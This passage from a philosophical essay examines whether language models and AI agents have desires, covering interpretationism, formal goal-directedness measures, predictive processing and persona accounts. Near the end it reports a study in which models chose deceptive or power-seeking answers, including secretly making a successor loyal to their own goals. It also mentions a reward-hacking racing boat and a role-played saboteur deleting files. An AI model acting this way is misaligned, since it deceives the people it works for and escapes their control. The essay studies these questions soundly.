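Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They don't object that a chatbot can only write, since a person whose whole life took place in text could still want things. They are impressed by coding agents, which divide a task into parts, often write out a plan, test the result and try again when something fails. They are most troubled that a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means.

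Goldstein and Levinstein offer two possible replies. The first is that each conversation may create a separate agent, so an agent playing chess in one conversation wants to win and has no interest in the poetry written in another. Models would then have real desires, but short ones, and a plot lasting months would need something to carry it from one conversation to the next. The second is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the variation, and the inconsistent answers are lies. This reply needs an independent way to determine what would please the user. Otherwise every answer counts as an attempt to please, and the explanation is no better than saying that an apple falls because it wants to. They conclude that the evidence so far does not settle whether models have the stable dispositions that desire requires.

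### Three complications for AI agents

Goldstein and Levinstein list three features of AI agents that make it harder to ascribe desires to them. One is that the goal comes from outside, because a user writes it into the prompt. Many human goals also come from other people. If an accountant reconciles the books by Friday because her manager asked her to, she still wants to finish by Friday. Stalnaker's definition doesn't refer to where a desire came from, so on a dispositional view this complication matters little. The accountant still differs from the AI agent, because she has her own reasons for doing what her manager asks, such as her salary, and she can resign.

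Another complication is that agents have no lasting memory between sessions. Some people with severe amnesia are in a similar position. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, went on enjoying crosswords for decades, which is good evidence that a standing desire can survive without new memories. But he kept his character and many of his older memories, whereas an agent keeps only the tendencies that training has left in its parameters. He also could not have carried out a long secret project without leaving himself notes. Developers can let agents keep notes between sessions, so this complication applies to some agents more than others.

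The third complication is that *an agent's dispositions may be shallow*. Following Raphaël Millière, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that training leaves a model with tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt. Its apparent goals may be a patchwork of the text it learned from, later training and whatever the developer and user have written. A person's motives are also a patchwork of upbringing, biology and other people's demands, and a man may be patient with customers and short-tempered at home. The comparison depends on how small a change is enough to replace one motive with another and how often this happens, which only experiments on both people and models can establish.

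It is easy to find a person with any one of these features, but much harder to find one with all three. An agent has a weaker claim to a desire than the accountant or Molaison if it takes its goal from a prompt, forgets it when the session ends and would drop it if someone rephrased the request. A critic could reasonably base her argument on this combination, but she would then have to accept that the argument weakens as developers build agents that remember more and are harder to divert.

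### Passing too cheaply

A common objection to interpretationism is that it attributes desires too freely. Dennett treated even a thermostat as having very simple beliefs and desires. But as Frankish explains, he insisted on ascribing no more than prediction requires. A thermostat cannot tell rooms or temperatures from other things, so it does not believe that the room is too hot. At most it wants to keep something or other in a certain state, and acts when it believes that the state is wrong. Dennett also advised against the intentional stance where another stance would predict just as well, and anyone who knows how a thermostat works can predict its behaviour without mentioning desires.

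Lederman and Mahowald treat ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, in much the same way. Even if it fooled someone for an hour, they say, beliefs and desires would not explain its behaviour well. The hypothesis that it looks up stock responses is more accurate, because it also predicts ELIZA's blunders.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine in which programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins the way the present one has, and produces the next line. It would talk as well as a person, yet Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster. Nobody could build it. Even if only two words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations of a thousand words, or about 10³⁰¹, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument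 doesn't depend on building the machine, because it is about what intelligence is.

The reply that works against ELIZA fails against Block's machine, because the machine's list of answers is far too long for anyone to use. An observer would predict the machine best by supposing that it has beliefs and desires. An interpretationist can either accept that it has them, which is hard to believe, or add a requirement about how the behaviour is produced. The requirement could be modest, such as excluding any system that stores a separate answer for every case.

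Language models would meet that requirement, because they have far too few parameters to store every conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. A game of Othello can open in four ways, and the researchers who trained it left one out of the training data. The network played just as well in games that opened that way. This is good evidence that it had learned something general about the game, but not that it wanted to win.

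John Searle objected to the whole approach. When someone says her lawn is thirsty because nobody has watered it, she is talking *as if* it had a desire, whereas her own thirst is real. If behaviour were enough for desire, Searle thought, water running downhill would be trying to reach the bottom. Interpretationists reply that gravity explains the water's motion better than any desire does. They also ask where the line between real and as-if desires would fall. Frankish, following Dennett, thinks any such line would be arbitrary.

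Searle's distinction wasn't arbitrary, because he tied genuine mental states to consciousness. A thirsty woman can feel her thirst, while a lawn that needs water feels nothing. If language models are not conscious, his test would separate them from people. Anyone who accepts the test would then have a principled reason to deny that models want things, though it has no bearing on what a model will do.

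### Many beliefs and one desire

Frankish accepts Dennett's approach but thinks that language models want almost nothing. He asked ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac's wedding. It answered that Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, that he was therefore not in Rome that day, and that an admirer who wanted to visit the site of the wedding should go to Berdychiv. Frankish argues that one could have predicted these answers only by supposing that the model believed Balzac had married there. In another trial it gave Paris as the location, but Frankish still thinks the model has millions of beliefs.

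Someone who takes the intentional stance ascribes to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. Frankish thinks a language model has no needs and gains nothing from informing or comforting anybody. He therefore ascribes to it a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which a player receives text and must produce a cooperative response. Similarly, a chess computer wants only to play chess. He calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a lot and want very little. According to Frankish, Dennett approved of this argument. Late in life, Dennett also came to think that he had underrated how much it matters to be built from living cells.

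Frankish considers whether people might also be playing the chat game. He answers that what people say is connected to everything else they do, and that making sense of all of it requires attributing many more desires to them. This is a good reason to treat people differently from a chatbot that only writes, but a weaker reason to treat them differently from a system that also edits files, runs programs and spends money. To predict what a coding agent will do when a test fails, an observer has to suppose that it wants the test to pass. Frankish could call this a subordinate desire, which the agent has only because it wants to play the game. But if the game includes whatever a user may ask for, an observer can predict very little from the desire to play it and has to rely almost entirely on the subordinate desires.

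Frankish is not reassured by how limited a model's desires are. People can often manage one another by appealing to each other's interests, and he thinks this can't be done with a system that has none.

### Quasi-desires

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a way to use the intentional stance without deciding whether machines really want things. According to DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-desire for something if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing a desire for it. Roughly, this means that ascribing the desire makes sense of what the system does and helps to predict what it will do in a wide range of cases. The term implies nothing about whether the system is conscious.

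DeVita objects that such explanations are psychological in name only and may miss whatever is distinctive about a model's inner states. A robot vacuum cleaner behaves as if it wanted to find dust, he says, but that description does not capture what is going on. He would replace "desire" with a neutral account in which a system takes a query, draws on its stored information, ranks the possible outputs and returns the best one. But in his account the system ranks outputs "relative to some goal", which presupposes the goals that critics say machines lack.

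People have quasi-desires too, because the definition covers anything whose behaviour fits. A man who buys coffee every morning has a quasi-desire for coffee, but philosophers disagree about what else he has. An interpretationist thinks a desire is nothing more than this, so the prefix "quasi" is unnecessary for the man and for any machine whose behaviour fits as well as his. Searle would say the man also has a conscious state, and Fodor would say he has an inner representation of the coffee. Churchland might say he has a quasi-desire but no desire.

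A critic can therefore accept that an AI agent has quasi-desires and deny that it has desires, as long as she says what else people have and why she thinks the agent lacks it. But Chalmers holds that quasi-desires can play some of the main roles of desires in explaining behaviour, so a warning about what the agent will do could be based on quasi-desires alone.

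## Formal tests for goals and what they leave undetermined

For Dennett and Chalmers, it matters whether ascribing a desire to a system helps to predict what it does. Some researchers have turned this question into a calculation, which requires a record of behaviour and a list of rival explanations but no view about minds. The calculation works the same way for a person, a mouse or a program.

### Agent or device

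Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a sequence of actions. The system may be an agent, which picks the actions that best serve some goal, or a device, which follows a rule linking what it has just observed and done to what it does next. If both seemed equally likely at the start, the probability that it is an agent is

P(agent | actions) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

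*G* is the probability that an agent would take the observed actions. The agent's goal is unknown, so *G* is an average over a list of possible goals, weighted by how likely each one was beforehand. *D* is a similar average over a list of possible rules. An agent with error rate ε takes a best action with probability 1 − ε.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the only possible goals. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its moves were over 200 million times as probable under the device explanation as under the agent explanation. When it went straight to a balloon, its moves were over 900 times as probable under the agent explanation. In another trial it headed for one balloon, then turned towards a different one. This looked like a device's behaviour until the researchers allowed for agents that occasionally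 switch goals. A test of human goals would also have to allow for this.

The result also depends on which goals the observer lists. The boat that circled to collect points in OpenAI's racing game would look like a device to anyone who had listed only reaching the finish line. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the probability as relative to what the observer already knows.

### A mover on a grid

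A simpler case shows what kind of evidence matters most. Suppose a mover takes ten steps east and reaches a target, and at each step east was the only one of four directions that led there. An agent would have one of 16 equally likely targets, with the other 15 in other directions, and would step the right way 90% of the time. The probability of these ten steps would then be 1/16 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.022. If the mover picked directions at random, the probability would be (1/4)¹⁰, or about 0.00000095.

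So the agent explanation easily beats chance. But the mover might be a device with a habit of moving in one fixed direction, equally likely to be any of the four, which it also follows 90% of the time. This explanation gives the observed moves a probability of 1/4 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.087, which is four times what the agent explanation gives. It does better only because the lists contain fewer directions than targets. With 100 possible habits instead of four, the agent explanation would have done better.

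Now suppose the experimenter moves the start to the other side of the target, and the mover walks ten steps west to reach it.

| Explanation | First run | Both runs together |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with one of 16 targets | 0.022 | 0.0076 |
| Device with one of four directions | 0.087 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Random mover | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ |

The agent explanation is now favored over the device explanation by a factor of about 26 trillion. Had the mover kept walking east, away from the target, the habit explanation would have been favored just as strongly. Reaching an outcome once is therefore only weak evidence of a goal, but the evidence becomes strong if the mover reaches it from places where a habit would fail.

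A cleverer device could follow the rule "step towards the target, wherever it is", and would match the agent in both runs. Orseau and colleagues find a similar tie in the thermostat, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. When the rule is complicated, the goal becomes the simpler description. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, picks moves with a network that only reacts to the current position. Describing the network's rule takes a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. So showing that a network merely reacts to its input does not show that it lacks a goal in this sense.

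Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model text maps of 300 grids and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. When they swapped the start and the goal, they found no statistically significant change in how closely it followed the shortest routes.

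But the target came from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would keep its target if someone typed a different one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposed test, based partly on American case law about intent, that checks whether a system's goal survives deliberate attempts to redirect it.

Arghal and colleagues also put a key in a maze without a door, where it had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. People act from habit in a similar way when they set off for a new office and find themselves on the way to the old one.

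### A score for goal-directedness

A goal can also explain behaviour to a greater or lesser degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for this, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The score measures how much better one can predict the mouse's moves by assuming that its goal is to reach the cheese than by tossing a coin.

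To calculate it, one needs a model of a mouse that seeks cheese imperfectly:

*q*(*d* | *s*) = exp(β*U*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*d*′, *s*)).

Here *q*(*d* | *s*) is the probability of move *d* when the cheese is on side *s*. *U*(*d*, *s*) is the utility of that move, +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not. The sum runs over every available move *d*′. The number β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better move, and at β = 0 it moves at random. For a single decision, the score is

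MEG = max over β of E[ln *q*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)],

where *n* is the number of available moves and E is the average over what the mouse actually does. For this mouse the best prediction averages −0.50 and the coin toss −0.69, so it scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum.

A mouse that always turned left would find the cheese half the time and score zero, because the cheese's position varies. If the cheese were always on the left, the same habit would score 0.69.

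MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if the "goal" is to take exactly those actions. They therefore see little point in scoring a language model against the text it produces. A low score may also mean that the researchers didn't think of the right goal. To calculate the score, researchers must try out alternative ways of behaving in the same environment. This is easy for a program in a simulator, but there is no practical way to do it for a person's career.

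A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases. Most people would say this mouse wants to avoid cheese, but it might want the cheese and always choose the wrong way.

### Preferences that behaviour cannot reveal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed that behaviour cannot rule out that possibility, even though it sounds silly. The paper describes a person by a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, forgetfulness and bias. What she would do in every possible situation, written π, is then *p*(*R*).

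Now define a reversed planner, −*p*, that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its opposite, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If this planner also has the opposite reward function, the minus signs cancel:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

So a woman who wants bread and is good at getting what she wants behaves exactly like a woman who hates bread and is equally good at getting what she hates. Moving the bakery would not tell them apart, because both would act the same way wherever it was. The mover example avoided this problem only by assuming that agents usually step towards their targets.

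When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Reversing both makes the program only slightly longer. If it added five bits, and each extra bit halved a theory's initial probability, the ordinary reading would start out 32 times as probable as the reversed one, and no observation of behaviour could change that ratio. In another programming language, the reversed reading might have the shorter program.

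Other simple readings are even odder. The woman may have no preferences at all and a planner that just produces her behaviour, or she may value only doing whatever she does. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that these readings are simpler than any sensible one, which would have to include every detail of her biases. This claim is less secure than the reversal argument, because if brains produce behaviour by something like wanting and planning, the sensible reading might be the shortest. The reversed reading would still be nearly as short.

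All of this is about people. Armstrong and Mindermann were addressing engineers who hope AI systems will learn human preferences by watching what people do. A critic who says behaviour can never settle what a language model wants is right, but the same is true of people. Fitting a utility function to a model's choices does not avoid the problem.

The problem is harmless for many warnings about AI, because both readings predict the same actions. It matters if someone changes the planner. If developers made an agent better at getting what it wants without changing its reward function, an agent that wanted some outcome would bring it about more often, while one that had been trying and failing to avoid that outcome would start avoiding it.

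Examining how an agent works inside may help to identify its goal when its behaviour fits more than one. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, given her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. If Alice were a program, someone who knew which part of the code represented winning could read the code to see which explanation was right. If Alice were human, they would have to work out what parts of her brain represented.

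Arghal and colleagues tried something similar with their maze-solving model. They reconstructed a blurred map of the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. These errors look more like mistakes about the maze than a failure to aim for the target, although the researchers have not yet shown that the model relies on the map.

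### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property the system has on its own.

One of their arguments is that goals have no definite level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want cheese, this piece of cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. Experimenters can separate some of these by swapping the cheese for something else, but a finer distinction will always remain. This seems to be better evidence that wants are vague than that measurement fails. A man who wants coffee, for example, may have no view about which country it comes from.

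They also point out that in a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of seeking cheese as any other. Every mouse in such a maze gets a MEG score of zero, which is also the highest possible score there, so in their view all the mice count as equally goal-directed. But there is no evidence in a maze without cheese about whether a mouse wants cheese, so zero is a reasonable score.

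Their case of two mice is more troubling. One mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, and the other may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To choose well, each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Many AI agents deal with people and with other agents, so a measure designed for a single agent may not extend to them. But human negotiators face the same difficulty and still have goals. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent.

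Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the connection strengths which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to suggest that networks do not encode goals directly, though they admit that the classifiers may have been at fault. Sorting data points is also a minimal example of a goal. Arghal and colleagues could roughly locate the goal square from their model's activity while it ran, but a model can represent a target's location without aiming at it.

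A measurement can depend on the observer's choices without being arbitrary. The measured length of a coast depends on the length of the ruler, but surveyors who use the same ruler will agree, and Norway's coast is longer than Belgium's with any sensible ruler. Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to using such scores as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. Their argument also applies to mice, and nothing in it exempts people, so it cannot justify a demand made only of machines.

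### What people assume about one another

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond observation and a preference for simple explanations. One such assumption is that other people have goals. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) calls this an elementary part of how humans understand others, and notes that children consider both how much someone values a goal and how hard it is to reach.

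People also assume that others make certain kinds of mistake. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants watched animations of a figure searching a maze for one of three gems and had to say which gem it wanted. In some animations, the figure used up its keys too early and could no longer reach that gem. An observer who assumed perfect planning would rule out the right answer in those cases.

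The assumption that people are not reversed is harder to justify than it looks. Evolution cannot justify it, because natural selection acts on what creatures do, and the reversed woman behaves just as an unreversed one would. Instead, each of us reasons from our own case. We are usually pleased to get what we were trying to get, and we assume that other people are too, because their brains and bodies are similar to ours.

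That argument from similarity is weak for a network, but some of the other assumptions can be tested. An engineer has good reason to suppose that a network acts for a goal if this predicts its behaviour in varied tests, and the same is true for a person. Human needs such as food and company are a poor guide to what the network's goal might be. The prompt and the training records are better guides, and nobody has a comparable record of how a person's motives formed. But training, like evolution, selects for behaviour, so it does not rule out the reversed reading.

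Engineers also have to find out what mistakes a network tends to make. Someone who did not know that the maze-solver tends to make mistakes involving keys might conclude that its goal was to collect them. Even when engineers know about such mistakes, past behaviour has limits as evidence. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its behaviour alone, assuming that it acts on a model of the world. People face such limits with one another too, but they have seen other humans in many situations. Engineers can partly make up for having less experience with a network by restarting it from exactly the same point hundreds of times and changing one thing at a time, which nobody can do with a person.

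## Desires as predictions that make themselves true

People who doubt that a language model can want anything often say it only predicts the next word. But some neuroscientists and philosophers think human brains do little except predict, and that a desire is one of the brain's predictions. If they are right, a system that only predicts could have desires, though this would not show that any language model does.

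### Two ways to remove an error

According to predictive processing, a family of theories in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will get from the senses and compares them with the signals that arrive. When the two differ, the brain can revise its prediction. For example, someone who mistakes a coat on a door for a burglar revises her prediction when she turns on the light.

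In active inference, the brain can also remove the error by acting to make the prediction come true. Suppose a woman's brain predicts a body temperature of 37°C, but her body is slightly colder. She shivers or puts on a jumper, and the error shrinks. Movement is supposed to work the same way. When she reaches for a mug, her brain predicts, falsely, that her hand is already there, and her reflexes move the hand until the prediction is true.

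Whether the brain revises a prediction or acts on it depends on the prediction's *precision*, the weight it gets relative to incoming signals. *Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) explains goals as predictions with high precision. Some predictions about the state of the body have high precision from birth. Others gain it through habit, or because people take on the expectations of parents and friends. No kind of prediction always overrides the others, so the account is consistent with people going on hunger strike.

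Andy Clark applies this to desire in *Beyond desire?* (2019). He argues that desires are webs of prior beliefs, some of which bring about actions, so that a single kind of state serves as both belief and desire. Unlike Churchland, he does not conclude that people want nothing. But some supporters of predictive processing speak of a "desert landscape" in which predictions replace goals and desires.

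### The dark room

If brains only try to avoid prediction errors, people should want to sit in a dark, silent room, where they could predict darkness and always be right. The usual answer is that an outcome is surprising only relative to what a particular creature expects, so a bat might be content to stay there. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the problem a misunderstanding of the word "surprise", because people have prior expectations, some innate, of not being starved or dehydrated. A woman in a dark room will get hungry, which conflicts with her brain's prediction of a full stomach, and she can remove the error only by going out to eat.

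This answer can explain almost anything if theorists are free to choose the predictions. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* points out that a creature that sought out dark rooms would also be acting on an "optimistic" expectation that it will be sitting in the dark. The explanation is informative only when there is independent evidence for the prediction. There is plenty for body temperature, which the body holds steady in all kinds of weather, but much less for a love of poetry.

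*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) argues instead that a creature trying to reduce its errors over the long term has reason to be curious. Exploring may bring many surprises at first, but it leaves the creature better able to predict what happens later.

Klein (2018) argues in *What do predictive coders want?* that the proposed solutions either contradict the evidence or are impossible to compute in practice. One of his later arguments concerns a thirsty woman. For the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" to make her drink, it must resist revision. Otherwise, she could remove the error by no longer expecting a drink. But she has to drop the prediction when she learns that the tap water is contaminated. Her brain could store an exception for contaminated water, but it would then need exceptions for every other circumstance that might matter. If desires are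 separate from beliefs, she can simply stop wanting tap water.

### Can one state do both jobs?

In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) argue that one state cannot both move the body and track where it is. Giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it, so a prediction strong enough to move a hand to a mug cannot also keep track of where the hand is. Yet people can watch their own movements and correct them when something disturbs the reach.

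Yon and colleagues also point to drug addiction, in which some people expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel compelled to take it. Similarly, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel a strong urge to do something that they believe will have no effect. A supporter of Clark could say that the addict has two predictions, one about how the drug will feel and another about what she will do. This reply is possible, but it distinguishes predictions that track the world from predictions that drive action, which is close to what Yon and colleagues are asking for.

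Newer versions of active inference do separate the two. In these, an agent scores each available plan *a* by its expected free energy, and lower scores are better. One standard form is

*G*(*a*) = D[*Q*(*o* | *a*) ‖ *P*(*o*)] + E[H(*o* | *s*)].

*Q*(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to outcome *o* if it follows plan *a*, and *P*(*o*) is its prior probability for that outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *Q* is from *P* and is zero when they match. The last term, ambiguity, is how uncertain the agent would be on average about what it will observe even if it knew the state *s* of the world. The agent chooses each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−*G*).

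Suppose a woman expects to be warm with probability 0.8 if she turns on a heater and 0.2 if she doesn't. She can always tell whether she is warm, so ambiguity is zero. If her prior probability of being warm is 0.9, turning on the heater scores 0.04 and doing nothing scores 1.36, so she will turn it on about 79% of the time. If her prior is 0.1, the scores swap and she will leave it off about 79% of the time. Her beliefs about the heater are the same in both cases. Only *P*(*o*) has changed, so it functions as her desire, even though it is called a prior belief in the theory.

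The prior is slightly different from an ordinary desire. With the prior at 0.9, a heater that guaranteed warmth would score 0.11, slightly worse than the unreliable one, because the formula gives a better score for matching the prior than for getting as much warmth as possible. This oddity disappears if the prior is close enough to 1.

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that this version of the theory reintroduces desires. Its standard computer models store what the agent has learned about the world in two tables and its preferred outcomes in a third. In one of their examples, an agent prefers to see red but finds only blue wherever it goes. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. They conclude that supporters of predictive processing must choose between a theory with only one kind of state and a theory that explains all of human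 action.

The third table is the kind of identifiable component that critics ask to see in an AI system. But it is part of a computer model of a person, and the brain might not store preferences separately even if the model predicts behaviour well.

### Reward as evidence

A formula much like the one for choosing plans describes how reinforcement learning changes a language model. If developers trained a model only to maximise its reward, the ideal result would give the same top-scoring answer every time. To prevent this, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old models, multiplied by a number β. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible compromise is

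new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the original model gives a polite answer with probability 0.1 and a rude one with probability 0.9, and the reward is 1 for politeness and 0 for rudeness. At β = 0.5, the reward multiplies the polite answer's old probability by e², or about 7.39, which makes 0.739, and leaves the rude answer at 0.9. Dividing each number by their sum gives the polite answer a new probability of 0.45. At β = 0.25, the penalty is weaker, the multiplier is e⁴, and the new probability is 0.86.

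This has the form of Bayesian updating, which multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and then rescales. If one patient in ten has a disease, and a positive test is 7.39 times as likely in someone who has it as in someone who doesn't, then a patient who tests positive has it with probability 0.45. The model's old probability is the prior, and exp(reward/β) takes the place of the probability of the evidence.

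However, the "evidence" that makes polite answers more probable is an assumption that the model's answers are good by the graders' standard, rather than an observation about the world. The new probabilities therefore reflect both how people write and what the graders like. Korbak and colleagues connect this with active inference, which also describes desired behaviour with a probability distribution. But the heater example had separate terms for beliefs and preferences, while a trained network has one set of parameters for both.

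In the ideal case, someone who has both the old and new models can recover the reward. The polite answer's log odds rose from −2.2 to −0.2, and multiplying that increase of 2 by β = 0.5 gives the difference in reward, 1. The same can't be done for a person, because nobody has a copy of her from before she acquired her desires. Even for a model, though, the calculation recovers what the graders rewarded, and the network may have learned to pursue something else that earned the same scores.

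Real training only approximates the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the match with Bayesian updating holds as training converges, and that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for sequences of steps, so the result can also describe an agent working through a long task. It doesn't show that the agent has a separate representation of the reward or cares about it.

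### Predictors that act

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) describe language models as atypical active inference agents that learn to predict their input but mostly do not perceive the effects of their actions. They disagree with researchers who think models are too passive to count as agents, arguing that every word a model produces is a small action. People carry out plans that chatbots suggest, other software runs on the models' output, and some of the text ends up on the internet, where developers collect training data.

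A living creature perceives the effects of its actions at once. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that language models in 2023 got such feedback only when developers trained a new generation, about once a year, and that even then it was weak. They expected developers to make the feedback faster and stronger, for example by training models continuously on their own conversations. If developers do, the theory of active inference predicts that models will learn to change the world to fit their predictions, without anyone intending it.

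That prediction needs a further step. In ordinary next-word training, the text is already fixed when the procedure scores the network, so the network cannot improve its score by making the text more predictable. If a model's output enters its successor's training data, the successor will tend to write like the model, but this resemblance is not a drive to change the world. Reinforcement learning is a more likely source of such a drive, because the score can depend on the effects of the network's actions.

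Coding agents also have part of this feedback loop without further training, because they see the results of their own actions. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) explains that an active inference agent chooses its actions by working out what it would probably have done if it had achieved its goals. A network that predicts the steps a competent programmer would take to fix a bug does something similar, and it may well fix the bug. So a system that only predicts the next word can still steadily pursue a result.

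### Actors and characters

Kulveit and colleagues compare a model's training to overhearing human conversations that keep switching to another year, place and speaker. To predict such text well, a network has to continue the speech of a nurse, a conspirator or a medieval knight as each would. This suggests a *role-play account* of language models, in which an apparent desire belongs to the character the model is playing at the time. According to the related *persona account*, later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, far more likely than the rest. The assistant's traits then recur across conversations and help explain what the model does.

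Both accounts give critics a reason to doubt that the network itself wants what it appears to want, just as an actor who plays Macbeth does not want the Scottish crown. But the actor would refuse to use a real dagger because she has desires of her own, and a network may have no desires beyond those of its role to hold it back. An agent that plays a saboteur while it has access to a company's files would really delete them.

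If the role changes easily, as one account holds, a villain's apparent aims should disappear when the user starts a new story. If one persona persists, as the other holds, its aims should appear in conversations that have little else in common, and an interpretationist could then reasonably say that the persona has desires.

### Training on stories about AI

A language model that plays a character called "an AI assistant" may have learned the part from what people have written about AI, which includes many stories of machines that deceive their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such descriptions makes a model behave as they describe. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion words and pieces of words. The first had ordinary web text, and the second had web text with most discussion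 of AI filtered out. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved badly (third model) or well (fourth model).

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one, the model had to design its successor, and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks. The models chose the misaligned action, such as deceiving people or seeking power, at these rates:

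| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked answers at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% may show little more than a weaker preference for the good answer. The rise also did not carry over to the textbook questions. The effect of good examples is much more convincing, because it was large and did carry over. Many of these documents described an AI system considering the harmful option and explaining why it chose the other, so they may have taught the model reasons for avoiding harm in addition to the idea that AI systems avoid it.

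Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in conversation and safety. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. For whatever reason, the model trained on bad examples also ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text, so the bad examples did not simply produce a bad AI that later training failed to correct.

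The models were small, and Tice and colleagues did not repeat the training from different random starting points. The questions also tested which action a model would select, but its selections had no effect. An agent with tools might act differently.

The results fit the persona account, because changing the descriptions of AI in the training text changed how a model answered as an AI. They don't show that the model was trying to match a description. In active inference, a creature detects a mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses, and acts to remove it. Here, training on the documents changed the network's parameters before the model answered, and nothing in the experiment required the model to compare its behavior with a description.

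### The same formula in different mechanisms

An exponential formula like the ones above also describes the atmosphere. At a constant temperature *T*, the probability of finding an air molecule of mass *m* at height *h* is proportional to exp(−*mgh*/*kT*), where *g* is the strength of gravity and *k* is a constant. This is why the air is thin on mountains, but nobody thinks air molecules want to be near the ground. Supporters of active inference also apply their mathematics widely. Yon and colleagues mention proofs that any plausible living system, even a birch tree, behaves as though it had a predictive model of its surroundings. So the fact that the same equations fit a person and a language model is weak evidence that both have desires, and the mechanisms the equations describe matter more.

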